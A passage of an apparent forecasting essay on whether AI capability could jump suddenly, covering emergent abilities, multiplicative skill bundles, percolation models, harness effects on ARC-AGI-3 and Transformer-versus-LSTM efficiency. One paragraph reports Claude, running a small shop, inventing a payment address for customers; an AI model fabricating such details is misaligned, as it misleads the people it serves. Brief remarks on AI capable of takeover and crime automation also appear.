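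A learner can sometimes learn a task before its apparent prerequisites. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, some tasks could build on the answer to a "parent" task. The network learned the parents first when questions about the later tasks were only 1.1 times as common as questions about the parents, but when they were five times as common, it learned most of the later tasks first, apparently by finding ways to answer them directly. Liu and colleagues sometimes saw this in language models too. Combined tasks appeared no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases, but appeared before at least one component in the other 22. Some of those 22 cases may reflect the accuracy threshold, but they suggest that prerequisites are often less strict than they look.

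Even a strict prerequisite need not produce a jump. Once a network has the missing piece, it still has to learn each skill that depends on it, and the rarer skills will take longer. Progress would then speed up without jumping. A jump requires the dependent skills to be already present or very quick to learn. The clearest examples are tasks that require every one of several skills, and these belong with the case of a bundle of skills.

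All of these curves are smooth against compute, data or size rather than time, so a sudden increase in compute can still cause capability to jump in a short time.

### One test and a broad index

AI progress looks very different on a single test than on an average of many. ARC-AGI-2, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025 the best score was 3.0%, by OpenAI's o3. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

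The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and accounts for how difficult each benchmark is. The best score on the index rose from 147.1 in April 2025 to 155.6 in February 2026, with no break from its trend, even though one test went from almost entirely unsolved to mostly solved in nine months of that period.

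The ARC-AGI-2 scores do not by themselves show a jump in AI Impacts' sense, because other models came out between o3 and Gemini 3 Deep Think and each may have contributed part of the gain. They also do not show that one skill suddenly appeared. If a test's questions are all about equally hard, a steady rise in ability produces a steep rise in the score, because systems well below that level score close to zero and systems well above it score close to full marks. Scores may also rise because developers work harder on a test that has become famous.

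Michaud and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences between tests. Scores on a test will improve gradually if the skills it requires are spread widely along the sequence in which networks learn them. They will improve abruptly if the test requires only one skill, or several that the network learns at about the same time. A broad index draws on so many skills that its score should nearly always improve gradually.

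However, Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The gain of 8.5 points between April 2025 and February 2026 is about 10 points a year, so growth in those ten months was, if anything, a little slow. The change in 2024 was a rise in the growth rate, so progress was fast but still continuous. At 15 points a year, a single system would have to score about 150 points above the trend to count as a moderate jump under AI Impacts' definition.

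Someone who expects jumps can object that an averaged index can hide them. The parity experiments support this objection, since their averages stayed smooth while individual skills changed abruptly. An index could stay on trend in the same month that a system became able to design a pathogen or run a research project by itself. A smooth index is therefore good evidence that general performance did not jump, but weak evidence about any one ability. An ability's importance depends on what people can do with it, which may be unrelated to how many benchmark questions require it.

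### The premise about a broad measure

Premise 5 of the argument for a jump was that the gain shows up in a broad measure that people were already trying to raise. That premise is hard to satisfy if a unified learner improves as these models describe. Suppose a system gains 50 skills a year, and each adds about the same amount to the measure. One new skill is then worth about a week of progress, so a ten-year jump would require a single skill that adds as much as 500 ordinary ones.

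A unified architecture does not imply that such a skill exists. Someone arguing for a jump has to identify the skill and explain why the learner did not acquire it earlier, given how many tasks would have benefited. Byrnes has a candidate in the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that he thinks language models lack, which would be useful for nearly every difficult job. A system with that core would also be a new design rather than an old one with another skill, so we cannot use a scaling law fitted to language models to predict where it would start.

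But if most valuable skills depended on that core, a broad measure of them should have stalled. Instead, the best score on Epoch's index kept rising through February 2026. Existing systems may have learned many of these skills directly, without the core, as the networks did in Minniti and colleagues' experiment. In that case, part of the core's contribution is already in the trend, and its arrival would cause a smaller jump. Otherwise, the index leaves out the skills that still depend on the core, and the jump would have to appear in some other measure, such as the amount of work that firms can hand over completely to AI.

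## How a bundle of skills can jump when its last part arrives

In the last section, a late skill had little effect on the average because each prediction needed only one skill. Many jobs need several skills at once. A delivery robot that can cross a city but can't open a gate will deliver few parcels, however good its navigation is. A system like that can stay almost useless for years, then become useful when engineers finish one more part.

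### Average, product and minimum

Suppose a job needs ten skills, and let $s_k$ be the probability that the system performs skill $k$ correctly. There are three simple ways to combine them:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} s_k, \qquad \text{product} = \prod_{k=1}^{10} s_k, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_k s_k.$$

The average suits an exam that gives partial credit. The product suits a job that succeeds only if every part succeeds, provided the parts fail independently. The minimum suits a process limited by its weakest stage, such as an assembly line, which can run only as fast as its slowest station.

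If nine of the skills are at 0.95, the result depends on the tenth as follows:

| Rule | Tenth skill at 0.05 | Tenth skill at 0.50 | Tenth skill at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Product | 3% | 32% | 60% |
| Minimum | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The same improvement adds 9 points to the average and makes the product 19 times as large.

But the middle column shows that the product rises in a straight line with the tenth skill, by about 0.63 points for each point of improvement, so the job success rate improves gradually if the tenth skill does. The success rate jumps only if the tenth skill arrives quickly and the other nine are ready by then. Under the minimum rule, the second-weakest skill also limits the gain. If the ninth skill were at 0.20, raising the tenth to 0.95 would only lift the result from 5% to 20%.

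The choice of trend line can decide whether the last step counts as a jump, as with the Royal Navy's warships. Suppose all ten skills start at 0.05 and engineers raise a different one to 0.95 each year. Their product, the success rate, reaches 0.2% after eight years, 3% after nine and 60% after ten. A straight line through the first nine years rises about 0.35 percentage points a year, so the tenth year is a jump of about 161 years under AI Impacts' method. But the success rate has multiplied by 19 every year, including the last, so an exponential trend predicts the final result exactly and shows no jump.

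In practice, nobody could have fitted that exponential early on. After five years the system would succeed about once in four million attempts, so an ordinary test would show no successes. People who tested only the whole job would be surprised in year ten, even though separate tests of the ten skills would have shown steady progress.

### Long tasks

The product rule also applies to a task that repeats one skill many times. If a system gets each step right with probability $r$, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $r^n$. The length at which it has even odds is

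$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln r}.$$

A system that completes each step with 99% reliability can finish a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, it can finish a task of about 693 steps half the time. This gain of less than one percentage point raises the success rate on a 693-step task from about one in a thousand to one in two. If the error rate halves every year, the gain takes a little over three years. The length of task the system can handle doubles every year throughout, even though any single long task seems to become possible rather quickly.

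A new part could make the same change at once. Suppose engineers add a checker that finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes. A system that got 99% of steps right would then get 99.9% right, and could handle tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake is enough to make the task fail. Real mistakes are often harmless or easy to undo, and they tend to cluster. A system that fails because it doesn't understand something may fail in the same way each time it retries, and a checker with the same gap in its knowledge would miss the mistake.

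### Experiments with skills that combine

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues tested the product rule on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small, giving eight combinations. They trained a model on four of these and had it generate the other four. Separate classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the score was the product of the three.

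The model learned the four training combinations first. At around the twentieth pass through the data, it learned combinations that differed from a training example in one property. It learned the small blue triangle, which differed in two, only at around the fortieth pass, when the triangle's score rose suddenly. The last part to arrive was colour. The model had learned rough shapes and sizes early but was poor at changing colour until the end. A score that added the three probabilities instead of multiplying them rose smoothly over the same period. Okawa and colleagues call that curve deceptive because it rose while the model still could not draw the triangle.

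They also give a simple model of the effect. If a network has probability $p$ of acquiring each basic ability at each step of training, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all $n$ after $t$ steps is

$$P(n) = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

They argue that the rise gets much sharper as $n$ grows, but that depends on how we measure sharpness. With $p = 0.05$, a single ability goes from 10% to 90% between about step 2 and step 45. A combination of ten does so between about step 31 and step 89, which is a longer rise. It looks sharper because it stays below 10% for the first 30 steps, and because the step count at 90% is only about 3 times the step count at 10%, compared with 22 times for a single ability. That ratio sets the width of the rise on a logarithmic axis, which researchers usually use for compute.

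However, $P(n)$ averages over many possible training runs. In a single run, the combined ability is absent until the last basic ability arrives, and then it is complete. The jump is sudden in this model because the basic abilities are themselves all-or-nothing.

Okawa and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to large models. On photographs of faces, the order of learning held only partly. They also found that when one property appeared in training only together with small triangles, the model confused the two and drew triangles in place of circles. Further training on some of the missing combinations did not fix the error and sometimes overwrote what the model had already learned. So a part that arrives late may not fit a system that learned its other skills without it.

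In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) moved from pictures to an artificial language. Its grammar set word order, and a second set of rules controlled which words could go together. For example, a man could walk, but a telephone could not. The language had 900 things to describe and 18,000 properties, divided among ten classes. The researchers trained a small language model to write sentences, unscramble them and build them around given words.

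The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy on the rules for which subjects, verbs and objects go together jumped from almost zero to perfect. Shortly afterwards, it also improved suddenly at unscrambling sentences and at building them from given words, because both tasks needed those rules. The improvements were sudden under several measures, including loss.

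The model learned the rules about descriptions, such as which things can be tall, in a different way. Its accuracy stayed just above 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, and then rose slowly to 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorising the pairs it had seen could have produced at most 20%, so the model must have begun to infer new ones.

They explain the turning point with percolation, a theory from physics about how networks become connected. Draw a dot for every thing and every property, and join two dots when a sentence mentions them together. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, the model can infer that a lawyer can do other things a man does. With few lines, the dots form many small clusters and most inferences are impossible. A large cluster starts to form when the number of lines reaches roughly

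$$\sqrt{|E|\,|K|},$$

where $|E|$ is the number of things and $|K|$ the number of properties. For a single class of 90 things and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 lines out of 162,000 possible ones.

The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties, $|K|$, doubles the training needed before the climb begins, and the experimental results matched. The turning point for unscrambling sentences with descriptions grew much faster, in proportion to $|K|^{3/2}$, and Lubana and colleagues cannot explain why.

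In this version of percolation, the largest cluster starts from almost nothing at the threshold and grows in proportion to the number of lines added beyond it. Progress therefore speeds up sharply at the threshold but still passes through every intermediate level. A forecaster who looked only at the flat part before the threshold would badly underestimate what came next.

Both experiments trained a single network with one method, so both systems had unified architectures. They still behaved like bundles of skills because the tasks required several things at once. Whether a capability jumps can therefore depend more on the task's structure than on the learner's.

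### The dispute over emergent abilities

Large language models seemed to show the same pattern. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they give dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction if they had fewer than 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, did clearly better. On a test covering 57 school and professional subjects, several families of models did no better than guessing at around $10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute and far better at $3 \times 10^{23}$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$.

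In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring created the jumps. Exact-match scoring gives a point only when every digit of an answer is right, so the product rule applies and the score can rise sharply while accuracy on each digit rises smoothly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method can make gradual improvement look sudden, using GPT-3 models with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. With exact-match scoring, the ability to add and multiply appeared suddenly as models grew when answers had four or five digits. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits, performance improved gradually. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. A model that gets each of five digits right 30% of the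 time answers about one question in 400 correctly, so a 100-question test would probably record no correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified there appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. For LaMDA, a Google language model, abilities that emerged under multiple-choice grading disappeared when Schaeffer's team instead scored the probability the model gave to the right answer.

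Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had found that loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still flat. They doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks with short answers.

Another reply is that some tasks are all-or-nothing. A password with one wrong character doesn't open anything, and a program that fails one safety test may never go into use. Giving partial credit in such cases makes the graph smoother, but only by counting results that nobody can use. Lubana and colleagues add that a smooth score can also measure the wrong thing. If the right answer to a sum is 21, Schaeffer and colleagues' digit-counting method treats 22 and 11 as equally wrong, although 22 is much closer.

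The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Schaeffer and colleagues show that an ability can look sudden and unpredictable even when the underlying performance improves smoothly and predictably. A forecaster can therefore measure the accuracy of single steps and estimate when a whole task will become possible. The change is still sudden for a customer who needs the whole task. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that these abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. A forecaster would need to know in advance which smooth measure to watch.

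Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points in training on exam questions in English and Chinese. Scores stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain level and then improved, and the same bend appeared when the experimenters measured the probability of the right answer. This looks like the bend in the percolation model, where the slope changes on a task while loss over all text keeps falling smoothly.

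More recent research has mostly moved towards a mixed answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that smoother scoring removes some jumps and leaves others. For example, if researchers train the same model several times from different random starting weights, each run may either acquire an ability or lack it, while the average over many runs improves gradually with scale. *emergent capabilities arise rand ​omly*, by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues, traced such sudden and random learning to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words, according to arxiviq (2026). The network had to discover which few words mattered, which took longer in longer texts. A different architecture could speed this up.

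*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims that an ability emerged, including using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for changes inside the network that come before the visible improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested in October 2026.

This evidence indicates that abilities that depend on several others can appear abruptly on a task, sometimes under any reasonable score. But the evidence is limited, because the experiments cover narrow tasks, often in tiny networks, and most published examples from large models have wide gaps between one model size and the next. The largest GPT-3 model that Schaeffer and colleagues tested was 26 times the size of the second largest, so a steep but continuous improvement between them would have looked like a jump.

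### People can fill the gap

AI Impacts considers a version of the last-part argument called "Uneven skills". To replace a person at a task, a machine needs a minimum level of every skill the task involves. By the time its worst skill is good enough, its best ones may be far beyond human level. For example, self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles before the cars are safe enough for general use. Bicycle safety could then jump when those cars become common, and something similar could happen across many tasks when AI reaches human level overall.

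AI Impacts replies that if this happened whenever one kind of process replaced another, large jumps would be common, but they are rare. It also questions the assumption that a machine must replace the person all at once. People can usually combine a machine's strengths with their own, even if the combination is less efficient than a complete machine. For example, cars won't suddenly become better at navigation when they drive themselves, because human drivers already use computers to navigate.

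In the ten-skill example, suppose a person performs the tenth skill, and does it as well as the finished machine eventually will. The job then succeeds 60% of the time. If paying and waiting for that person uses up 40% of the value, what remains is 36% of the value of a job that always succeeds. Automating the tenth skill raises this to 60%. The same advance that would have multiplied the value by 19 without the person multiplies it by about 1.7.

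Partial versions help in the same way. A tenth skill at 0.50 would let the machine succeed 32% of the time on its own, which is enough for some customers if failures do little harm and are easy to notice. Developers can sell that version and use the revenue to pay for the next one.

AI Impacts also examines the "payoff thresholds" argument, in which gradual technical progress can produce a sudden jump in value. For example, boats may improve gradually until one can reach the next island, which makes it worth much more than the one before it. AI Impacts thinks such jumps should be less common than they seem, because people see the reward coming. In its example, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. If current guns manage 100 metres a second, manufacturers will spend heavily to reach 500, even if the new gun costs nearly a hundred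 times as much. Bullet speed may then jump while the value a buyer gets for each dollar hardly changes.

The same incentive applies within a bundle. When the tenth skill is at 0.05 and the others are at 0.95, a small improvement in the tenth raises the job's success rate 19 times as much as the same improvement in any other skill. Developers who know this will shift their effort to the tenth skill long before the other nine are perfect, so it will tend to catch up early.

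That argument depends on people recognising the bottleneck and making progress on it. AI Impacts says the argument is theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. A skill may be the last to arrive because money does not help much, for example if it depends on an idea that nobody has had. Developers may also misidentify the weak part, or not realise that fixing it would make a task possible. In those cases the incentive is too weak or directs effort to the wrong part, and a jump in value becomes more likely.

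AI Impacts also considers a variant in which value jumps when machines become slightly better than people, since people do almost everything in the economy. It doubts this too, partly because machines' advantage over people varies by task, so they would not overtake people everywhere at once.

### When the cushion fails

Having a person supply the tenth skill reduced the final step from a factor of 19 to 1.7 because the person's work used up only 40% of the value. If it used up 90%, automating that skill would still multiply the remaining value by ten.

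Speed is the clearest case, and AI Impacts accepts it as an exception. If computers can react quickly but cannot drive safely, a human driver cannot use their speed. Suppose a job takes ten skills, and a machine does nine of them in six seconds each while a person needs an hour for the tenth. The job takes just under 61 minutes. If the machine can also do the tenth in six seconds, the job takes one minute, which is about 61 times faster. Until the machine can do the tenth, speeding up the other nine saves almost no time.

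This matters most where an opponent or a physical process sets the pace. A defender who has to approve each response to a computer attack may lose to an attacker whose software acts alone. It also affects how many copies of an AI system a company can use. A million copies that each need an hour of expert help a day would require well over a hundred thousand full-time experts. Removing the need for that help could let the work expand very quickly, if enough computers were available.

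A person may also be unwilling to help. Someone planning a crime may have software that can do nine of the ten steps and know nobody who would do the tenth. A legitimate business can hire people to do what its software can't, but an attacker working alone may not have that option. Automating that last step could therefore increase economic value modestly while greatly increasing the ability to cause harm.

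A central question is therefore whether present systems still need people, and for how long. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI ability may remain "jagged", meaning that systems do well on some tasks and badly on others that seem equally difficult to us. She gives the example of a small shop that Anthropic let its Claude model run. Claude could choose stock, set prices and talk to customers, but it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked what they cost. It also sometimes told customers to send payments to an address it had invented, and a shop that receives no payments will fail even if it chooses its stock well.

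Toner expects AI's abilities to stay uneven because the unevenness has several causes. Developers can train a model intensively when a computer can check its answers, as in mathematics, but they have no good training signal for business strategy. A software project is already text that a model can read, while work in a university finance office depends on awkward websites, outdated guidance and knowing which colleague to ask. Other jobs involve opponents who try to mislead the system, or require manual work. If she is right, no single missing part explains why AI can't do most jobs, and the last part will arrive at different times in different occupations. Toner also expects combinations of people and AI to remain useful for a long time, with people handling what the AI does badly. She adds that change could still be very disruptive.

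### Learning on the job as the missing part

For AI to jump in capability across many jobs at once, it would have to gain one missing part that nearly all of them require. The ability to learn on the job is a common candidate. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but after a session ends it keeps only what other software saves and supplies to it later. A human employee, by contrast, becomes more useful over months by learning from mistakes and picking up preferences and details that nobody wrote down.

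Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this is the main reason language models have replaced so few office workers. He compared using these models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student written notes. He expected AI's value to jump sharply once developers solve the problem, because copies of a system could work in every occupation and combine what they learned. But he also expected companies to release a poor early version before anything that learns as people do. By December 2025 he had compared the problem to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and which developers have been improving ever since.

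Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that current systems lack this kind of learning, but he and Patel differ over how many other parts are missing. Karpathy told Patel in an interview that there are several, and that fixing them all would take about a decade. He expected the results to blend into existing economic growth. Byrnes's missing core would be something deeper than memory.

Patel's argument allows for a jump, since a part that every long job needs could improve them all at once. But memory also comes in degrees. Notes, search over past conversations and longer context windows are weak versions of it that each provide some of the benefit. Under the product rule, raising memory from 0.50 to 0.95 would less than double the success rate. The effect would be much larger only if the existing substitutes add very little, which is hard to measure because a system with good notes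 can look like one that has learned.

Researchers have also suspected that a model lacked a part it turned out not to need. Wei and colleagues describe Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture, which reads text in only one direction, and proposed trying a model that reads in both. Later PaLM, a Google model that also reads in one direction, scored clearly above chance at 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough without the architectural change. This is a reason for caution when someone says that a particular failure proves a part is missing, though it doesn't mean that scale will also supply learning on the job.

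### One model in two harnesses

A recent result shows how much a part outside the model can matter. In ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles, a system must discover the rules and goal of small interactive environments. People can solve all the environments. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Each came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it sees. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

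Both scores came out on the same day for the same model, so the 37-point difference did not come from a larger model or months of further research. It is good evidence that a bundle's performance can depend heavily on one supporting part, and that testing a model with a weak version of that part can greatly understate what the complete system can do. A company could add such a part quickly, perhaps without retraining anything.

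The result is weaker evidence that a bundle of skills jumps when its *last* part arrives. If good context management were strictly necessary, Astra should have scored close to zero without OpenAI's version, but it scored 62.7%. Either the standard harness included a usable substitute or Astra could manage without one. Under the product rule, moving to the second harness multiplied success by about 1.6. The same factor would raise a model that scored 30% in the standard harness to only about 48%, assuming it could use the same features, so the part adds more when the rest of the system is strong.

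The extra 37 points are also a small jump by AI Impacts' measure. The best score in the standard harness had risen by 10 to 12 points a month since March, so the second harness added three or four months of progress, well short of ten years. The comparison is rough because that trend was extremely fast and only half a year old. Managing context within a game is also still far from learning a job over several months. The model's weights do not change, and the result doesn't show that Astra would remember in one task what it worked out in another.

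## Whether a new architecture arrives at full strength

The argument that a unified architecture would cause a sudden jump depends on the architecture not having been found yet (premise 1) and on its first useful version being near full strength (premise 2). According to AI Impacts, premise 1 matters because finding a missing algorithm might cause a jump, while a known one mostly needs more hardware.

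Language models keep getting better as developers add compute. This would happen if the models contained the right algorithm, but it could also happen for years if they contained a worse one, so we can't tell from this improvement which they contain. Even if they lack the right algorithm, its discovery could be a minor event, depending on how well the first version works compared with whatever people are using by then.

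### How rare jumps are

AI Impacts doubts that even finding a missing algorithm would cause a jump in AI capability, because such jumps are rare in technology. In an investigation it described as unfinished, it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and it knew of several other likely cases. It found no convincing argument that the chance of a jump in AI is far above this "extremely low base rate", though it considers the question open.

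We can't turn five cases into a probability without knowing how many technologies AI Impacts examined. The right comparison group is also unclear. Most technologies probably don't depend on a single missing idea, so the rate for all technologies may be too low for one that does. But to justify a higher rate, we would first have to establish premise 1, that AI depends on such an idea.

Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that very profitable technologies rarely have a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. He lists a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Chain reactions may not count because they had to wait for nuclear physics, but Byrnes replies that AI may also be waiting for some piece of understanding. He adds that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics,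 might have a short, elegant proof that nobody has found despite a million-dollar prize.

These examples support premise 1 better than premise 2. They show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, even a profitable one, but they are weaker evidence of how much changes when somebody finds it. Wheels came late to suitcases but did not transform travel. Nuclear weapons are the only case here with an enormous measured jump.

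### A slightly worse version first

Christiano's argument that cruder AGI will come first and transform the world is mainly an objection to premise 2. He reasons that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the economy, and collected six months of huge profits.

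Christiano applied the same reasoning to generality. If a general system is much more useful than a narrow one, designers will accept a slow or expensive one, so general systems should appear early, while they are still weak. He added that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights.

AI Impacts considers the possibility that AGI may either work well or not work at all, just as half of a word processor is not a useful product. It replies that people function well enough despite being far less capable than an ideal AGI would be.

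When Yudkowsky debated Christiano in 2021, he accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that their impact is proportional. He argued that a system with 95% of the final technology may have much less than 10% of the final impact. The prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but it was useless as a power source. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas carried a tenth as many transactions. Yudkowsky also expected regulation to limit the economic effect of weaker AI. For example, designing a vaccine faster helps little when approval takes most of the time.

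Christiano thought the important question was whether developers build the first version before or after it would be a very big deal. He expected them to build it somewhat before. His example was Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant from that year, which he considered far better than any earlier demonstration but still nearly useless. He agreed that people can quickly improve a technology that nobody has spent much on. But he expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before AGI, which would leave few easy gains.

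Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's rule has exceptions, but not how common they are. Christiano's argument also depends on investment, so it is much weaker for a design that investors have ignored, which is the kind Byrnes predicts.

### Why a weak version might go unnoticed

Byrnes accepts that there will be weak versions of his new kind of AI but doubts that anyone will care about them. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, which gives even a limited model a great deal of human knowledge. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself. His example is deaf children in Nicaragua who created their own sign language with no grammatical language around them. A language model trained on text without any grammar would not do that.

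A learner that starts from nothing will do badly at first, and language models are hard to beat. Until it can do something they can't, it will attract little attention or money. Byrnes compares its position to that of probabilistic programming today, a method of building statistical models that has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but that most people in AI ignore.

This defence of premise 2 relies heavily on the word "useful". The first useful version would be strong because existing systems already do everything a weak version could do.

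But better language models also reduce the size of the jump. Suppose superintelligence is at 100 on some scale of ability, language models gain 1 point a year, and the new design gains 1 point a month. If it overtakes language models at 60, people see it gain another 40 points in 40 months. If it overtakes them at 90, they see it gain another 10 points in ten months. They have less warning in the second case, but the jump equals ten years of language-model progress instead of 40.

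Both climbs are fast but continuous if developers release a new version every month, because each version adds about one year's worth of progress. A jump requires one version to add most of the improvement, which could happen if a single training run produces most of it or if the developers keep the intermediate versions private.

Byrnes also challenges people who expect a slow climb to say what would cause it. A slow climb would require some obstacle that lets the new design do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he says, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers that describe the brain in great detail.

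### Hybrids and slow refinement

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt suggests that early versions of the new design might already be better than people at some tasks but need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Researchers would then have to remove that inefficiency step by step, which would take a little over six years if they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with a much more powerful cluster will train a system that automates much of AI research.

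He also doubts that weak versions would have to compete with language models, since developers could combine the two. A hybrid might beat an ordinary language model long before the new design could on its own, and its gains would then blend into the existing trend. Even if brains don't learn mainly by imitation, developers could modify a brain-like system to learn from a huge amount of human text.

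Byrnes thinks this would make the system worse. He imagines adding a module to a person's brain that makes her repeat what she has heard in similar situations. He expects it to interfere with her understanding, because she would no longer stop to ask what an unfamiliar remark meant. He also doubts that developers could usefully attach parts of the new design to a language model. He thinks the cortex is what matters, and that AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful methods.

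Nobody has built the new system, so both predictions are guesses. But Greenblatt's assumes less, because it requires only that developers find some way to use the data, even if the brain's own algorithm does not benefit from imitation. For instance, developers could let the new learner query a language model for facts.

Greenblatt also replies that a simple design can take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet these models took many years to develop. Another commenter suggests that the brain may rely on about 20 separate innovations, so researchers who had found only some of them might build an AGI that was very expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled worker.

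A third commenter points out that copying a machine differs from inventing it. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. If researchers reach the new design by copying the brain, its first working version could be fairly complete, even if every stage in the brain's evolution was useful.

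In response to the point about language models, Byrnes asked what all those years of work had changed. Research on the history of language models partly answers that question.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time and update a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced them, relies on attention instead. Both designs use a single learner, so the switch is a useful test of whether a new general architecture arrives at full strength.

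Researchers measure such a change by its *compute-equivalent gain*, or how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that all improvements to language-model training between 2012 and 2023 together produced a gain of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

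The researchers first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimizer, which adjusts the network's weights, or the method of marking word order. Most changes made less than a twofold difference to efficiency. The gains also overlapped, so a modern Transformer measured 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate estimates.

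Next they trained models of different sizes on the same collection of web text. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained a "retro" Transformer, replacing four modern components with older ones. For each design they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law.

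The Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

The other change that mattered more at larger scale was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. An influential recipe from 2020 put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase model size and training data together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction from published formulas instead of training new models.

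Extending everything to 2023 compute, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, they reconstructed a total gain of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, or about 1,309 together before rounding. Because gains multiply, their shares are easier to compare using logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 1309}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88.$$

Two innovations account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. This is evidence against Christiano's claim that key insights had mattered relatively little in AI.

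The exact totals are much less certain than the pattern. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two innovations still accounted for most of it. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. An Epoch AI newsletter post about an earlier version of the paper called the extrapolation "heroic" because it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

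The Epoch post also offers better training data as a rival explanation for much of the progress. According to the post, AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which a growing advantage from old innovations would not explain. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data, and Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times their total.

### Why the gain grows with compute

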